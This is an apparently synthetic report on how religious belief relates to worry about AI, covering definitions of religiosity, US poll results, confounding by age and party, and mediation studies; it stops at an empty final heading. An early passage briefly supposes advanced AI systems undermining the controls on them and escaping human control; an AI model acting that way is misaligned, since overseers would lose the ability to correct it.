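# Religious belief, human dignity and AI risk messages for faith communities

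## Religious audiences, AI risk and the terms used here

AI risk messages for faith communities are warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) that clergy, campaigners or scholars address to religious believers, usually in the language of the believers' own tradition. A preacher may tell a congregation that machines have no soul, or compare AI companies to the builders of the Tower of Babel. Charities have begun to fund such work, and social scientists have tested whether religious messages on other political subjects change listeners' views. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where it mostly concerns Protestants and Catholics.

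The gravest of these warnings concern catastrophic AI risk, meaning the possibility that AI causes deaths on a vast scale, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". AI systems might cause this by undermining the controls on them, or people might cede control passively, for instance by relying on AI for one important decision after another. A preacher can warn against this passive loss of control without claiming that any machine has goals of its own, which may make it an easier subject for a sermon.

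Experts disagree about how likely all this is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, some experts find human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The journalist Milla Ling-Davies found Christian thinkers divided too when she interviewed several in Britain for *AI takeover* (Evangelicals Now, September 2026). One of them, the research scientist John Wyatt, thought talk of extinction "seems overblown" but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

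### Why campaigners, churches and researchers care

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has funded religious work on AI. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000 each. The institute offered the money because it thinks religious leaders can set moral "red lines" in ways that others cannot. It also argues that small, largely secular groups in the United States and China hold most of the power over AI, so communities with other worldviews must act soon if they want to keep their own visions of a good life. The winning projects include Reform Jewish training for rabbis, a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, a conference in Utah with Latter-day Saint hosts, and a Hindu-led statement from India.

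Other campaigners stress trust and reach. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs a project on religious voices and AI with money from the Future of Life Institute because, it says, faith leaders bring "the trust of millions" to the debate. The Alliance for Secure AI argues in *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, a draft web page for recruiting pastors, that "Pulpits reach where policy can't". These are the hopes of organisations that want clergy as allies. People who trust a pastor on matters of faith may or may not trust the pastor's views on AI.

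Churches have spoken about AI for their own reasons, without waiting for campaigners to supply them. Pope Leo XIV addressed the subject in a 2026 encyclical, a formal papal teaching letter. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Gina Christian, 2026) describes how the American Catholic bishops set up a group on AI and met technology leaders. In October 2025, Christian and Jewish leaders signed a joint statement in Rome, which Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* presented as a call to preserve human dignity and human control. Technology executives have also asked faith leaders for moral advice, as PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reports.

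Researchers approach the subject from the broader question of how much religious messages change political opinions. These messages reach huge numbers of people every week and are often political, but that doesn't show how persuasive they are.

### Four ways of being "religious"

A claim about what religious people think of AI depends on whom the pollster counts as religious. *Making Sense of Polls About Religion*, by Frank Newport, a senior scientist at the polling firm Gallup, sorts measures of religion into identity, importance, belief and behaviour. Gallup alone has used more than 25 measures over the decades. In this report, affiliation means the religious group that people name as their own, whatever their level of practice. Religiosity means how religious they are, which a survey may measure by attendance, prayer, belief or the stated importance of religion.

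The best figures on religious affiliation in the United States come from the Pew Research Center's Religious Landscape Study, which surveyed 36,908 adults between July 2023 and March 2024. Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) report in *Decline of Christianity in the U.S. Has Slowed, May Have Leveled Off* that 40% of adults are Protestant, 19% are Catholic, 3% belong to other Christian groups (including Latter-day Saints and Orthodox Christians) and 29% have no religious affiliation. Most of the unaffiliated describe their religion as "nothing in particular"; 5% of all adults are atheists and 6% are agnostics.

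The remaining groups are small. Jews are 1.7% of adults, Muslims 1.2%, Buddhists 1.1% and Hindus 0.9%. A nationally representative poll of 1,000 people would include about 17 Jews and 12 Muslims, too few for a usable estimate of either group. This is one reason American polls about AI provide much more information about Protestants and Catholics than about anyone else.

Religiosity varies within these groups. In the Pew study, 83% of adults believe in God or a universal spirit, but only 33% attend services at least once a month. Since 29% are unaffiliated, at least 12% of American adults must believe in God or a universal spirit and belong to no religion. These people count as religious when a poll compares "believers" with "nonbelievers", but not when it compares the affiliated with the unaffiliated.

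Some pollsters combine several measures. The research firm Barna counts as a "practicing Christian" someone who identifies as Christian, attends church at least monthly and strongly agrees that faith is very important in their life. Barna's *Faith's Shrinking Influence* (2025) reports that 24% of adults meet all three criteria, down from 46% in 2000. Most people who call themselves Christian are therefore outside the group. The decline also makes trends within the group hard to interpret. If practicing Christians became more worried about AI, part of the change could come from less committed members leaving the group rather than from anyone changing their mind.

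"Evangelical" is even harder to define, and Newport notes that it has no standard definition. Broadly, an evangelical is a Protestant who identifies as evangelical or holds a defined set of evangelical beliefs. Some pollsters count anyone who claims the label, others add "born again" to the question, and others classify people by denomination. When Lifeway (2015) announced a definition based on belief, estimates of the evangelical share of American adults ranged from 23% to 35%.

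Lifeway Research, a Christian polling organisation, had worked out that definition with the National Association of Evangelicals. To qualify, a person must strongly agree with four statements:

- the Bible is the highest authority for what the person believes;
- it is very important for the person to encourage non-Christians to trust Jesus Christ as their Savior;
- Jesus's death on the cross is the only sacrifice that could remove the penalty of sin;
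- only people who trust in Jesus alone as their Savior receive eternal salvation from God.

Someone who only "somewhat" agrees with even one of these statements does not qualify. In Lifeway Research's *2025 State of American Theology Study*, a survey of 3,001 adults, the shares who strongly agreed with the four statements were 36%, 30%, 41% and 35%, in the order given above. No more than 30% of adults could therefore have qualified. A 2017 Lifeway Research study found that 15% of adults qualified, and that fewer than half of the people who call themselves evangelical did. Many people who qualified did not call themselves evangelical.

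| Test | Share of US adults | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Believes in God or a universal spirit | 83% | Smith and colleagues |
| Identifies as Christian | 62% | Smith and colleagues |
| Prays at least daily | 44% | Smith and colleagues |
| Attends services at least monthly | 33% | Smith and colleagues |
| "Practicing Christian" | 24% | Barna |
| Evangelical Protestant, by denomination | 23% | Smith and colleagues |
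| Evangelical by belief (2017) | 15% | Lifeway Research |

The figures come from different surveys and years, so small differences between rows mean little. The 23% and the 15% also describe partly different groups, since a person can belong to an evangelical denomination and fail the belief test, or belong to another denomination and pass it.

### Image of God, human dignity and the views that challenge them

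Much religious writing about AI rests on Genesis 1:26-27, where God makes humans in his own image. This teaching, known as *imago Dei* (Latin for "image of God"), sets humans apart from animals and, on most readings, from anything that humans make. Human dignity is the worth that every person has simply as a person, and that others must respect. A Christian may hold that people have dignity because they bear God's image, but a secular critic of AI companies can defend it on other grounds, so the word "dignity" appeals to people who want to bring both groups into a coalition.

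Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for example by greatly extending life or joining brains to computers. Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, grants that the view has some supporters in the technology industry but argues that many people at the AI labs share the Catholic Church's "pro-human vision". Posthumanism is a family of views that deny that humans have a special, central place, and some posthumanists would welcome successors to humanity. The Future of Life Institute lists both ideas among the things religions should reckon with, describing them as the merging of humans with machines and excitement at the prospect of a "successor species".

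Neither view is the same as indifference to catastrophic AI risk. A transhumanist who hopes to live for centuries has good reason to fear an AI that kills everyone, while a believer who rejects all enhancement of the human body may think talk of extinction absurd.

### Three messages about one danger

Speakers can support the same warning with different religious reasons. The invented sentences below differ only in the reason given for the same demand.

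- A human-uniqueness message rests on what humans are and machines are not: "Only human beings bear the image of God, so we must stop companies from building AI that nobody can control."
- A hubris message accuses AI developers of overreaching, "playing God" or building a new Tower of Babel: "AI developers are grasping at a power that belongs to God, so we must stop companies from building AI that nobody can control."
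- A stewardship message rests on a duty to care for what God has entrusted to humans: "God has placed the earth in our care, so we must stop companies from building AI that nobody can control."

The first sentence is a claim about human nature, the second about the motives of engineers, and the third about the listener's own obligations. A listener could find one obvious and another offensive. For example, an engineer in the congregation might well accept the duty of care but resent the charge of playing God.

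Actual speakers don't fit these distinctions as neatly. Two of the people Ling-Davies interviewed, the astrophysicist and minister David Wilkinson and the Baptist minister Mike Jackson, cited Babel, the story in Genesis 11 of a people who try to build a tower up to heaven. Wilkinson used it to urge care, and blamed both utopian companies and fearful politicians for the hype. A message about hubris also doesn't need scripture. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Mark Beall, who signed a 2025 statement against superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks). Beall warned that superintelligence without safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris", but did not mention God or the Bible.

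### Associations and message effects

Two easily confused kinds of evidence bear on how believers respond to such warnings. One is a survey association, which is a difference between existing groups. In September 2025, Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly. Among those with evangelical beliefs by the four-statement test, 67% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of the rest.

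Evangelical belief may have caused that 12-point gap, but the survey cannot establish that it did. Concern also varied with education, region and denomination, and people with evangelical beliefs may differ from other churchgoers in all three. The question was about AI's influence on Christianity, not human extinction. Nobody in the survey heard a warning, so the gap does not show what effect a sermon would have.

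A message effect is the difference in average opinion between people randomly assigned to see a message and people randomly assigned not to see it. Suppose 500 people read the stewardship sentence and 500 do not. If 54% of the readers then favour strict limits on AI, compared with 50% of the others, the estimated effect is 4 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have been alike beforehand, apart from chance differences.

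The measured effect of a religious message depends on what the comparison group sees. Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, distinguish two comparisons. Comparing a religious message with no message, or with something unrelated such as a weather report, measures the message's total effect. To isolate what its religious character adds, researchers need to compare it with a secular message of similar content. For example, they might compare a biblical appeal for charity with an appeal to common humanity.

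Sarkar and Coppock use the expectancy-value model to explain how a message can change a survey answer. In this model, people answering a question recall a few considerations, weight each by how prominent it is, and report the average. Suppose a churchgoer thinks that strict AI laws would delay medical cures (scored −1) and that machines should not rule people (scored +1). With equal weights, her answer is 0, or undecided. A stewardship message might add a third thought in favour of the laws, which gives (−1 + 1 + 1)/3, or one third. A human-uniqueness message might instead double the weight of her thought about machines, which gives (−1 + 2 × 1)/3, also one third. A religious message and its secular counterpart add the same new thoughts, so on this account any advantage of the religious version must come from the weights.

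A group that is more worried about AI is not necessarily easier to persuade. For example, a message might raise support for limits on AI from 60% to 62% among weekly churchgoers and from 40% to 42% among people who never attend. Support is 20 points higher among the churchgoers both before and after the message, but the effect is 2 points in each group.

A listener hears a warning about AI with existing beliefs about God, machines and perhaps the companies that build them. The speaker, who may be a pope, a pastor or an engineer, makes a claim about what AI could do and gives a moral reason to act on it. The speaker's identity is a source cue, meaning information about who endorses a claim, and it can change the listener's opinion apart from the claim's content. If the listener's opinion does not change, that result alone cannot show whether the listener distrusted the speaker, disbelieved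 the claim or already agreed with it.

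## Whether religious people worry more about AI

By late 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

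Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, dealt more directly with catastrophic AI risk. It found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which danger concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

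Figures this high make a religious gap hard to see. Suppose worry follows a bell curve and believers are more worried than nonbelievers by 0.3 standard deviations. If 50% of nonbelievers call themselves concerned, 62% of believers will, a gap of 12 points. If 73% of nonbelievers do, 82% of believers will, a gap of 9 points. Quinnipiac also found that 91% of adults think it important to set up guardrails for AI. With agreement that high, the gap would be about 4 points, which would be hard to detect in an ordinary poll.

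Pollsters can partly avoid this ceiling by looking only at the strongest answers, such as Quinnipiac's 38%, or by asking a question that divides people more evenly. Using such a question, the Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

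People also worry about different AI risks. A churchgoer may fear that chatbots will mislead the faithful but never think about human extinction, while an atheist may do the opposite. Much of the polling of religious people is about the first kind of fear and provides little evidence about their fear of extinction.

### Worry about what AI will do to faith

The Lifeway survey of Protestant churchgoers, run in September 2025, belongs to this first kind. It found that 61% agreed they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, half of them strongly, while 28% disagreed and 11% were unsure. Concern varied more between some denominations than the 12 points that separated churchgoers with and without evangelical beliefs. Among Presbyterian and Reformed churchgoers 64% were concerned, and among Baptists 62%, but only 48% of Methodists were. Concern varied less with attendance, as 31% of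 those who came one to three times a month said they were not concerned, against 26% of those who came more often.

The survey included only churchgoers, so it cannot show whether religious people worry more about AI than others do. Among churchgoers, the groups that worry most are not always the most interested in hearing a sermon about AI. Of those with some college education but no degree, 67% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, but only 38% would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI. Of those with a graduate degree, 58% were concerned and 52% would value such a sermon.

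Lifeway also surveyed pastors about using AI to prepare sermons. Christianity Today (2026) reports that 58% of evangelical pastors raised the concern that God shares his Word through people and AI is not a person, compared with 51% of mainline pastors (those in the older and generally more liberal Protestant denominations). Mainline pastors were more likely to worry about plagiarism (65% to 56%). The objection that AI is not a person is a human-uniqueness argument, but here it is about preaching, and a pastor could hold it while thinking AI is perfectly safe.

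*AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* draws on Barna surveys of 1,514 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the following month. In these surveys, 74% of all adults, 83% of practicing Christians and 94% of pastors were concerned about AI misinterpreting scripture. The figure for all adults includes practicing Christians. If they made up 24% of the sample, as Barna estimates they do of the country, then about 71% of the other adults were concerned, about 12 points lower than among practicing Christians.

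That 71% is striking because many of these people seldom open a Bible. *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (Church Times, 2025) reports that Pew found something similar in 2025, with 73% of about 5,000 Americans wanting AI kept out of religious advice altogether. Some of the secular respondents may have been expressing a general distrust of AI, and would have called themselves concerned about almost anything it might do.

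Barna also found that 73% of practicing Christians were concerned about people losing their faith because of AI, 72% about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, and 65% about AI beginning to act as a replacement for God. Pastors were more concerned than practicing Christians about AI acting as a replacement for God (79%) and less concerned about AI replacing spiritual leaders like themselves (63%).

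Many of the same Christians trust AI with their own religious lives. Among practicing Christians, 48% said they would completely or somewhat trust it to help them grow spiritually, and 34% agreed that its spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Since 83% worry about misread scripture, at least 31% must both have that worry and trust AI with their spiritual growth. Only 12% of pastors expressed the same trust.

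People can worry about AI's mistakes and still use it. In Barna's related report *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation*, only 5% of pastors said AI should refuse to answer questions about contested passages. So even pastors, the most worried group, mostly object to AI getting the Bible wrong rather than to AI answering questions about it. Barna has also found that practicing Christians use AI more often than most Americans, at work and in private.

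Barna did this research in partnership with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. *The Ghost(writer) in the Machine*, a hostile commentary on church technology by five4faith, describes a Gloo subscription service that answers life's biggest questions and adapts its answers to what the user already believes. Survey results in which Christians want spiritual help from AI but fear that it will misread scripture could help Gloo sell its Christian alternative. This doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but it would be useful to have a pollster with no commercial interest in the results ask the same questions.

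### Worry about AI as a danger to society

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence*, a poll of 1,067 likely voters from April and May 2025, is a useful source on the second kind of worry. Rasmussen ran it with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank with its own positions on AI policy. The pollsters told voters that AI was becoming a significantly more important part of the economy and society, and asked how concerned they were about it. They also asked whether AI would be used more to empower or to control individuals over the next decade.

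The table shows the results by voters' self-reported faith. "Evangelical Christian" and "Protestant" were separate choices, so the Protestant row leaves out Protestants who preferred the evangelical label. The margins of error are approximate and assume a simple random sample, so the real ones are probably wider.

| Faith | Voters | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Margin on the previous column | Expect AI to control people |
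|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical Christian | 189 | 34% | 69% | ±7 | 45% |
| Protestant | 211 | 34% | 77% | ±6 | 41% |
| Catholic | 256 | 30% | 73% | ±5 | 42% |
| Jewish | 56 | 27% | 70% | ±12 | 44% |
| Muslim | 16 | 40% | 74% | ±21 | 32% |
| Atheist | 90 | 28% | 71% | ±9 | 50% |
| Other | 249 | 28% | 68% | ±6 | 39% |
| All voters | 1,067 | 31% | 72% | ±3 | 42% |

Of the three Christian groups combined, 73% were concerned, compared with 71% of atheists. Evangelicals were 2 points less likely than atheists to be concerned, but the samples are so small that the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points less to 9 points more. Evangelicals were 6 points more likely than atheists to be "very concerned", a measure less affected by the ceiling, but that difference is also well within the margin of error.

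On other questions the atheists looked at least as wary as the Christians. Half of them expected AI to be used mainly to control people. They were also the most supportive of a law requiring developers to design AI that protects constitutional rights. Sixty-three percent of atheists strongly supported it, compared with 50% of evangelicals, even though the question named freedom of religious expression as one of those rights.

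The poll doesn't show how agnostics or the large "nothing in particular" group answered, because the results don't list them separately. They are presumably counted under "Other", with Hindus, Buddhists and anyone else who found no label that fitted. The question was also about AI in general, so a voter worried about losing a job would have given the same answer as one worried about extinction.

Another large survey has a similar headline figure but splits its results by party, education and state, not by religion. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, from a national sample and larger samples in six states. Nationally, 36% of voters called AI "a big threat" and 35% called it "concerning", while 21% found it intriguing and 8% exciting. The Institute for Family Studies, which produced the study, opposes federal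 attempts to stop states from regulating AI and says so in the report.

In one test that does concern a religious message, they showed voters statements by public figures without naming the speakers. The most popular, with 60% agreeing, was Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". 44% agreed with Senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against the working man, and 38% with a statement by Sam Altman of OpenAI about the benefits of faster scientific progress. Because voters did not know the words were the pope's, his authority cannot explain the result. His statement was also the easiest to accept, since he was asking engineers to think about morality and not accusing anyone.

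Older polls found believers more worried. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found evangelicals more likely than other Christians to agree strongly that AI threatens humanity's future, though this comparison was only among Christians. In the American Bible Society's *New Study Indicates More Fear than Hope in Regard to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the society's John Farquhar Plake said Americans in general were more fearful than hopeful. He told The Christian Post that people of faith felt the same way, "but more so".

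Two years later, the society's findings had changed. Its January 2026 survey of 2,649 adults, covered by the Christian radio network K-LOVE in *New Data* (2026), found that people who engage closely with the Bible were more optimistic than others about the benefits of using AI. Of these people, 32% used it at least monthly for biblical insights. Someone can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still fear disaster, but a campaigner who relied on the 2024 survey to judge the mood of Bible readers would now be using outdated findings.

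More evidence may come from surveys already completed. The sociologist Brandon Vaidyanathan led "Beauty and Belief", a nationally representative survey of nearly 5,000 Americans that included several questions about AI. Gallup conducted the survey and the Templeton Foundation funded it. Catholic University of America's *Unpacking Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* describes the project but doesn't give its results on AI. A sample that size should include about 1,450 people with no religious affiliation, far more than Rasmussen's 90 atheists.

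Many pollsters could compare religious and nonreligious respondents by publishing one more column in their tables. For example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys of about 1,300 adults each and breaks down the answers by party, age and use of AI, but not by religion.

### How age or party can create a religious gap

Even a clear gap in worry about AI between believers and nonbelievers could be due to something other than belief, such as age. Suppose that in an invented town, 80% of people over 50 and 60% of younger people worry about AI, whatever their religion. If 70% of believers but only 30% of nonbelievers are over 50, then 74% of believers and 66% of nonbelievers will worry about AI, and the gap will be due entirely to age.

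| | Worried, over 50 | Worried, under 50 | Worried, all ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 believers | 56 of 70 (80%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 74% |
| 100 nonbelievers | 24 of 30 (80%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 66% |

Within each age group, believers and nonbelievers are equally worried, but a pollster who compared only the last column would report that believers are 8 points more worried. The invented 20-point age gap is close to the real one in the Rasmussen poll, where 82% of voters aged 65 or over were concerned, compared with 63% of those under 30.

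Party can also make religious people look more worried about AI. In the Rasmussen poll, 69% of evangelicals had voted for Donald Trump in 2024, compared with 21% of atheists. When Republicans worry more than Democrats, evangelicals will therefore tend to look more worried than atheists, even if their faith contributes nothing. Republicans did worry more for several years after 2021, which is when the Reuters/Ipsos poll was taken, but the party gap has since closed. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats are more concerned than excited. If the religious gap came only from party, it should have closed too.

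These other factors can also hide a difference in worry between religious and nonreligious people. Practicing Christians use AI more than most people, and people who use AI tend to worry less about it. If religious belief itself made people worry more, practicing Christians' heavier use of AI could cancel out the difference in a simple poll.

Researchers try to separate such influences with regression, which estimates how worry varies with religiosity among people who are alike in the other ways the researchers measured. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) applies regression to answers that 1,330 American adults gave in May 2024. The respondents came from a commercial panel matched to the census on age, sex, education, region and race, and were not a random sample. They rated, from 1 to 7, how religious they were and how concerned they were about eight possible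 outcomes of AI, including faked recordings in an election, cancer treatment by a robot, robot companions for small children and machines that become conscious.

Each extra point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 more points of concern (standard error 0.02). This association is statistically clear but small. It amounts to about half a point between people at the two ends of the religiosity scale (6 × 0.08 = 0.48). For comparison, women were 0.27 points more concerned than men.

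Although people who were more religious were more concerned about AI, they supported its further development about as much as less religious people did. Religiosity also had no clear relation to whether people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. Use of tools like ChatGPT mattered far more than religiosity. People who had used them were less concerned about AI and much more supportive of it.

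The half-point estimate could be too high or too low. Palm and colleagues recorded respondents' ages, but their published results list no age variable among the controls, so the estimate may be too high for the same reason as in the invented town. It may be too low because the regression compares people with the same level of trust in science and the same view of how cautious innovators should be. If religion makes some people worry about AI by lowering their trust in science, the religiosity figure of 0.08 leaves out that effect and understates the total difference that religion makes.

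The study's eight outcomes did not include human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so it cannot show whether more religious people have a greater fear of catastrophic AI risk. On a narrower subject, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) links religiosity in the general public to support for regulating or banning AI that has subjective experiences, in an analysis that does control for age.

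### Smaller religions and other countries

The Rasmussen figures for Muslims and Jews rest on very few people. The 74% of Muslims who were concerned amounted to about 12 people out of 16, so one different answer would have moved the figure by 6 points. The estimate for Jewish voters is better because it comes from 56 people, but its margin of error is still 12 points either way. A pollster would need a random sample of about 33,000 American adults to reach 400 Muslims, so surveys of these groups usually have to recruit extra members deliberately.

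State-level results are a poor substitute for data on individuals' religion. Utah, where Latter-day Saints are the largest religious group, was one of the six states that Toscano and Stone sampled heavily, and its voters were slightly more favourable than the national average to candidates who were tough on AI companies. But so were voters in Louisiana and Michigan, which have quite different religious populations. The Utah sample also includes many people who are not Latter-day Saints, and they could account for the difference.

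Evidence from outside the United States often comes from students. In *My Boss the Computer*, Mantello, Ho and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,015 students from 48 countries at an international university in Japan. They asked about employers using "emotional AI", software said to read people's feelings, to hire and monitor staff. They found that 52% of the students were concerned about being managed by AI.

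Muslim students had the least favourable attitude after the researchers allowed for other characteristics, with an estimate of −0.16, compared with −0.10 for Christians and −0.05 for Buddhists. These estimates are very uncertain. The standard deviation for the Muslim estimate is 0.10, so the true value could well be zero, and the three estimates overlap too much to rank the groups confidently. Among Muslims and Buddhists, the association was stronger for students who were more religious. The students answered in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and their attitudes to employers' use of face-monitoring software don't show whether they worry about AI escaping human control.

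Kozak and Fel (2024) also studied university students, in Poland. According to Palm and colleagues' summary, students with strong religious beliefs seemed more prone to fear of AI than nonreligious or religiously neutral students. This agrees with the small association found in the United States, and it comes from a mostly Catholic country. But students are younger and better educated than the people in most congregations, and the fear studied was an emotional response to AI in general.

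On the evidence so far, believers are more worried than other Americans that AI will misread scripture or weaken the church, but the gap is modest because most other Americans say they are concerned too. The evidence points to little or no difference in worry about AI as a danger to society, and it is inconclusive on worry about human extinction or loss of control. A pastor who preaches about those dangers can expect most of the congregation to be uneasy about AI already, but has no good reason to think they are more alarmed than neighbours who don't attend church.

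## Why belief makes some people wary of AI and others open to it

Some religious beliefs may make people wary of AI and others may make them receptive, so religion could strongly influence what people think of AI even if polls find little average difference between believers and nonbelievers. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate emotions about AI, slightly more positive than negative, while nonbelievers had the most varied and intense emotions. A year earlier, the same researchers reported that strongly religious Polish students seemed more prone to fear AI.

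### Why belief might make people wary

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys that link religiosity to negative attitudes towards AI. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people tended to be more anxious about AI. In a sample of 411 religious Americans, the more religious tended to see AI as more of a threat. The American survey therefore compares devout believers with less devout ones, not believers with atheists.

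The researchers tested three possible explanations in the American survey:

- moral progressivism, or roughly how liberal someone's moral views are, since devout people may hold more traditional views and distrust a technology that promises to change society;
- belief that God created humans in his image, which could make a machine that talks and reasons seem like an affront;
- aversion to playing God, the feeling that humans should not use certain powers even if they can.

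The researchers concluded that social identity and "moral attitudes toward interfering with nature" may help explain the link. Those moral attitudes most closely match an aversion to playing God. They don't single out belief in the image of God in their summary, though most human-uniqueness messages rest on that teaching. This omission is weak evidence about how much the belief contributed.

Other evidence suggests that believers connect AI with playing God. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) report in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that religious people see automation as less compatible with religion than the sciences. In a supplementary experiment, 498 religious people rated several fields on statements such as "People who work in this field are playing God". AI and robotics scored 0.4 points higher than medicine on a seven-point scale, and almost one point higher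 than mathematics.

Believers may also think that machines lack something a religious role requires. Hedrih (2024), in *Remarkable study examines the impact of real-life "robot preachers"*, describes three studies, one in a Buddhist temple, one in a Taoist temple and one online. Participants found robot preachers less credible than human ones because they believed robots are not conscious, and they also thought less of the institutions that used them. This is rare evidence from outside Christianity, but people who dislike robot preachers may not object to robots in other roles, such as factory work.

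### How mediation analysis works

Psychologists call a variable a mediator if it carries some of the effect of one thing on another. If religion makes people averse to playing God, and that aversion makes them fear AI, then aversion mediates the effect of religion on fear.

Suppose researchers ask survey respondents to rate their religiosity, their aversion to playing God and their fear of AI, each from 1 to 7. The analysis then has four steps.

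1. The researchers estimate how the mediator varies with religiosity. Each extra point of religiosity goes with 0.5 points more aversion. This is path a.
2. They estimate how fear varies with the mediator among people who are equally religious. Each extra point of aversion goes with 0.4 points more fear. This is path b.
3. They multiply the two paths to get the indirect effect, a × b = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An extra point of religiosity predicts 0.2 points more fear by way of aversion.
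4. They compare this with the total association. If an extra point of religiosity predicts 0.3 points more fear overall, the remaining 0.1 is the direct effect, which other routes must explain. Aversion therefore carries two-thirds of the association.

If either path is zero, the indirect effect is zero. For example, religious people might be far more averse to playing God than others, but this could not explain their fear of AI unless people with more of this aversion also tended to fear AI more.

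The calculation assumes that religiosity affects aversion and that aversion affects fear. A survey that measures everything at once cannot test this assumption. People who already fear AI might start to accuse its developers of playing God, in which case fear would cause the aversion. If the researchers swapped aversion and fear, their model would fit the data equally well.

Some other trait could also produce both the aversion to playing God and the fear of AI. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* links political conservatism to dislike of AI in uses such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis. If conservatism caused both, a preacher could talk a congregation out of its aversion to playing God without reducing its fear of AI. To find out, researchers would have to change that aversion themselves, for example by randomly assigning some people to read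 an argument about playing God, and then see whether fear of AI changed too.

### Why religious people ask chatbots for moral advice

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports that the more religious Americans are, the more often they ask chatbots for moral advice. They surveyed 348 people in March 2025 and 347 that September, and preregistered their hypotheses and methods for both surveys. They recruited participants online and balanced the samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

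The researchers measured religiosity by averaging how often people prayed and how often they attended services, each on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Participants used the same scale to report how often they asked an AI chatbot for moral advice. The two measures had a correlation of 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. People's own ratings of how religious they were predicted this use of chatbots somewhat less well, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.27.

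The researchers then tested several mediators together, so that the estimate for each one excluded what the others explained. The table shows these indirect effects. In the first study, for example, each extra point of religious practice was associated with 0.256 points more general advice-seeking (path a), and each extra point of general advice-seeking was associated with 0.882 points more use of chatbots for moral advice (path b). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.226.

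| Route from religious practice to asking chatbots | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General habit of seeking moral advice | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Seeing chatbots as a moral authority | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Open-mindedness on moral issues | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Seeing chatbots as humanlike | – | 0.01 |
| Deference to authority | – | −0.01 |
| Direct effect | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The general habit of seeking advice accounted for about 70% of the association between religiosity and consulting chatbots in the first study and 45% in the second. The researchers measured this habit by asking how often people sought moral advice from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Religious people consulted these sources more often too, so chatbots seem to be one more source for people who often seek advice.

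Belief in objective morality did not explain why religious people asked chatbots for advice. Zheng and colleagues had suggested that people who think morality is objective might care less about where moral advice comes from, since a true answer is true whoever gives it. More religious participants were more likely to see morality as objective, but this belief had almost no relation to asking chatbots for advice (path b was 0.00 in the first study and 0.04 in the second).

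The main result may be partly due to the design of the questionnaire. People used the same seven-point scale to report how often they prayed, sought advice from other sources and asked a chatbot, so anyone who tends to give high answers would have raised all three figures. The second route, through seeing chatbots as an authority, is less certain because religious practice no longer clearly predicted this view in the September study after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

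Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious people may be receptive to AI's moral advice "not despite their religiosity, but because of it". As they acknowledge, their surveys cannot establish that religiosity is the cause. The surveys also provide little evidence about smaller religions, since each sample contained about 200 Christians but only four Muslims, four Jews and three Buddhists.

### Whether thinking about God increases trust in AI

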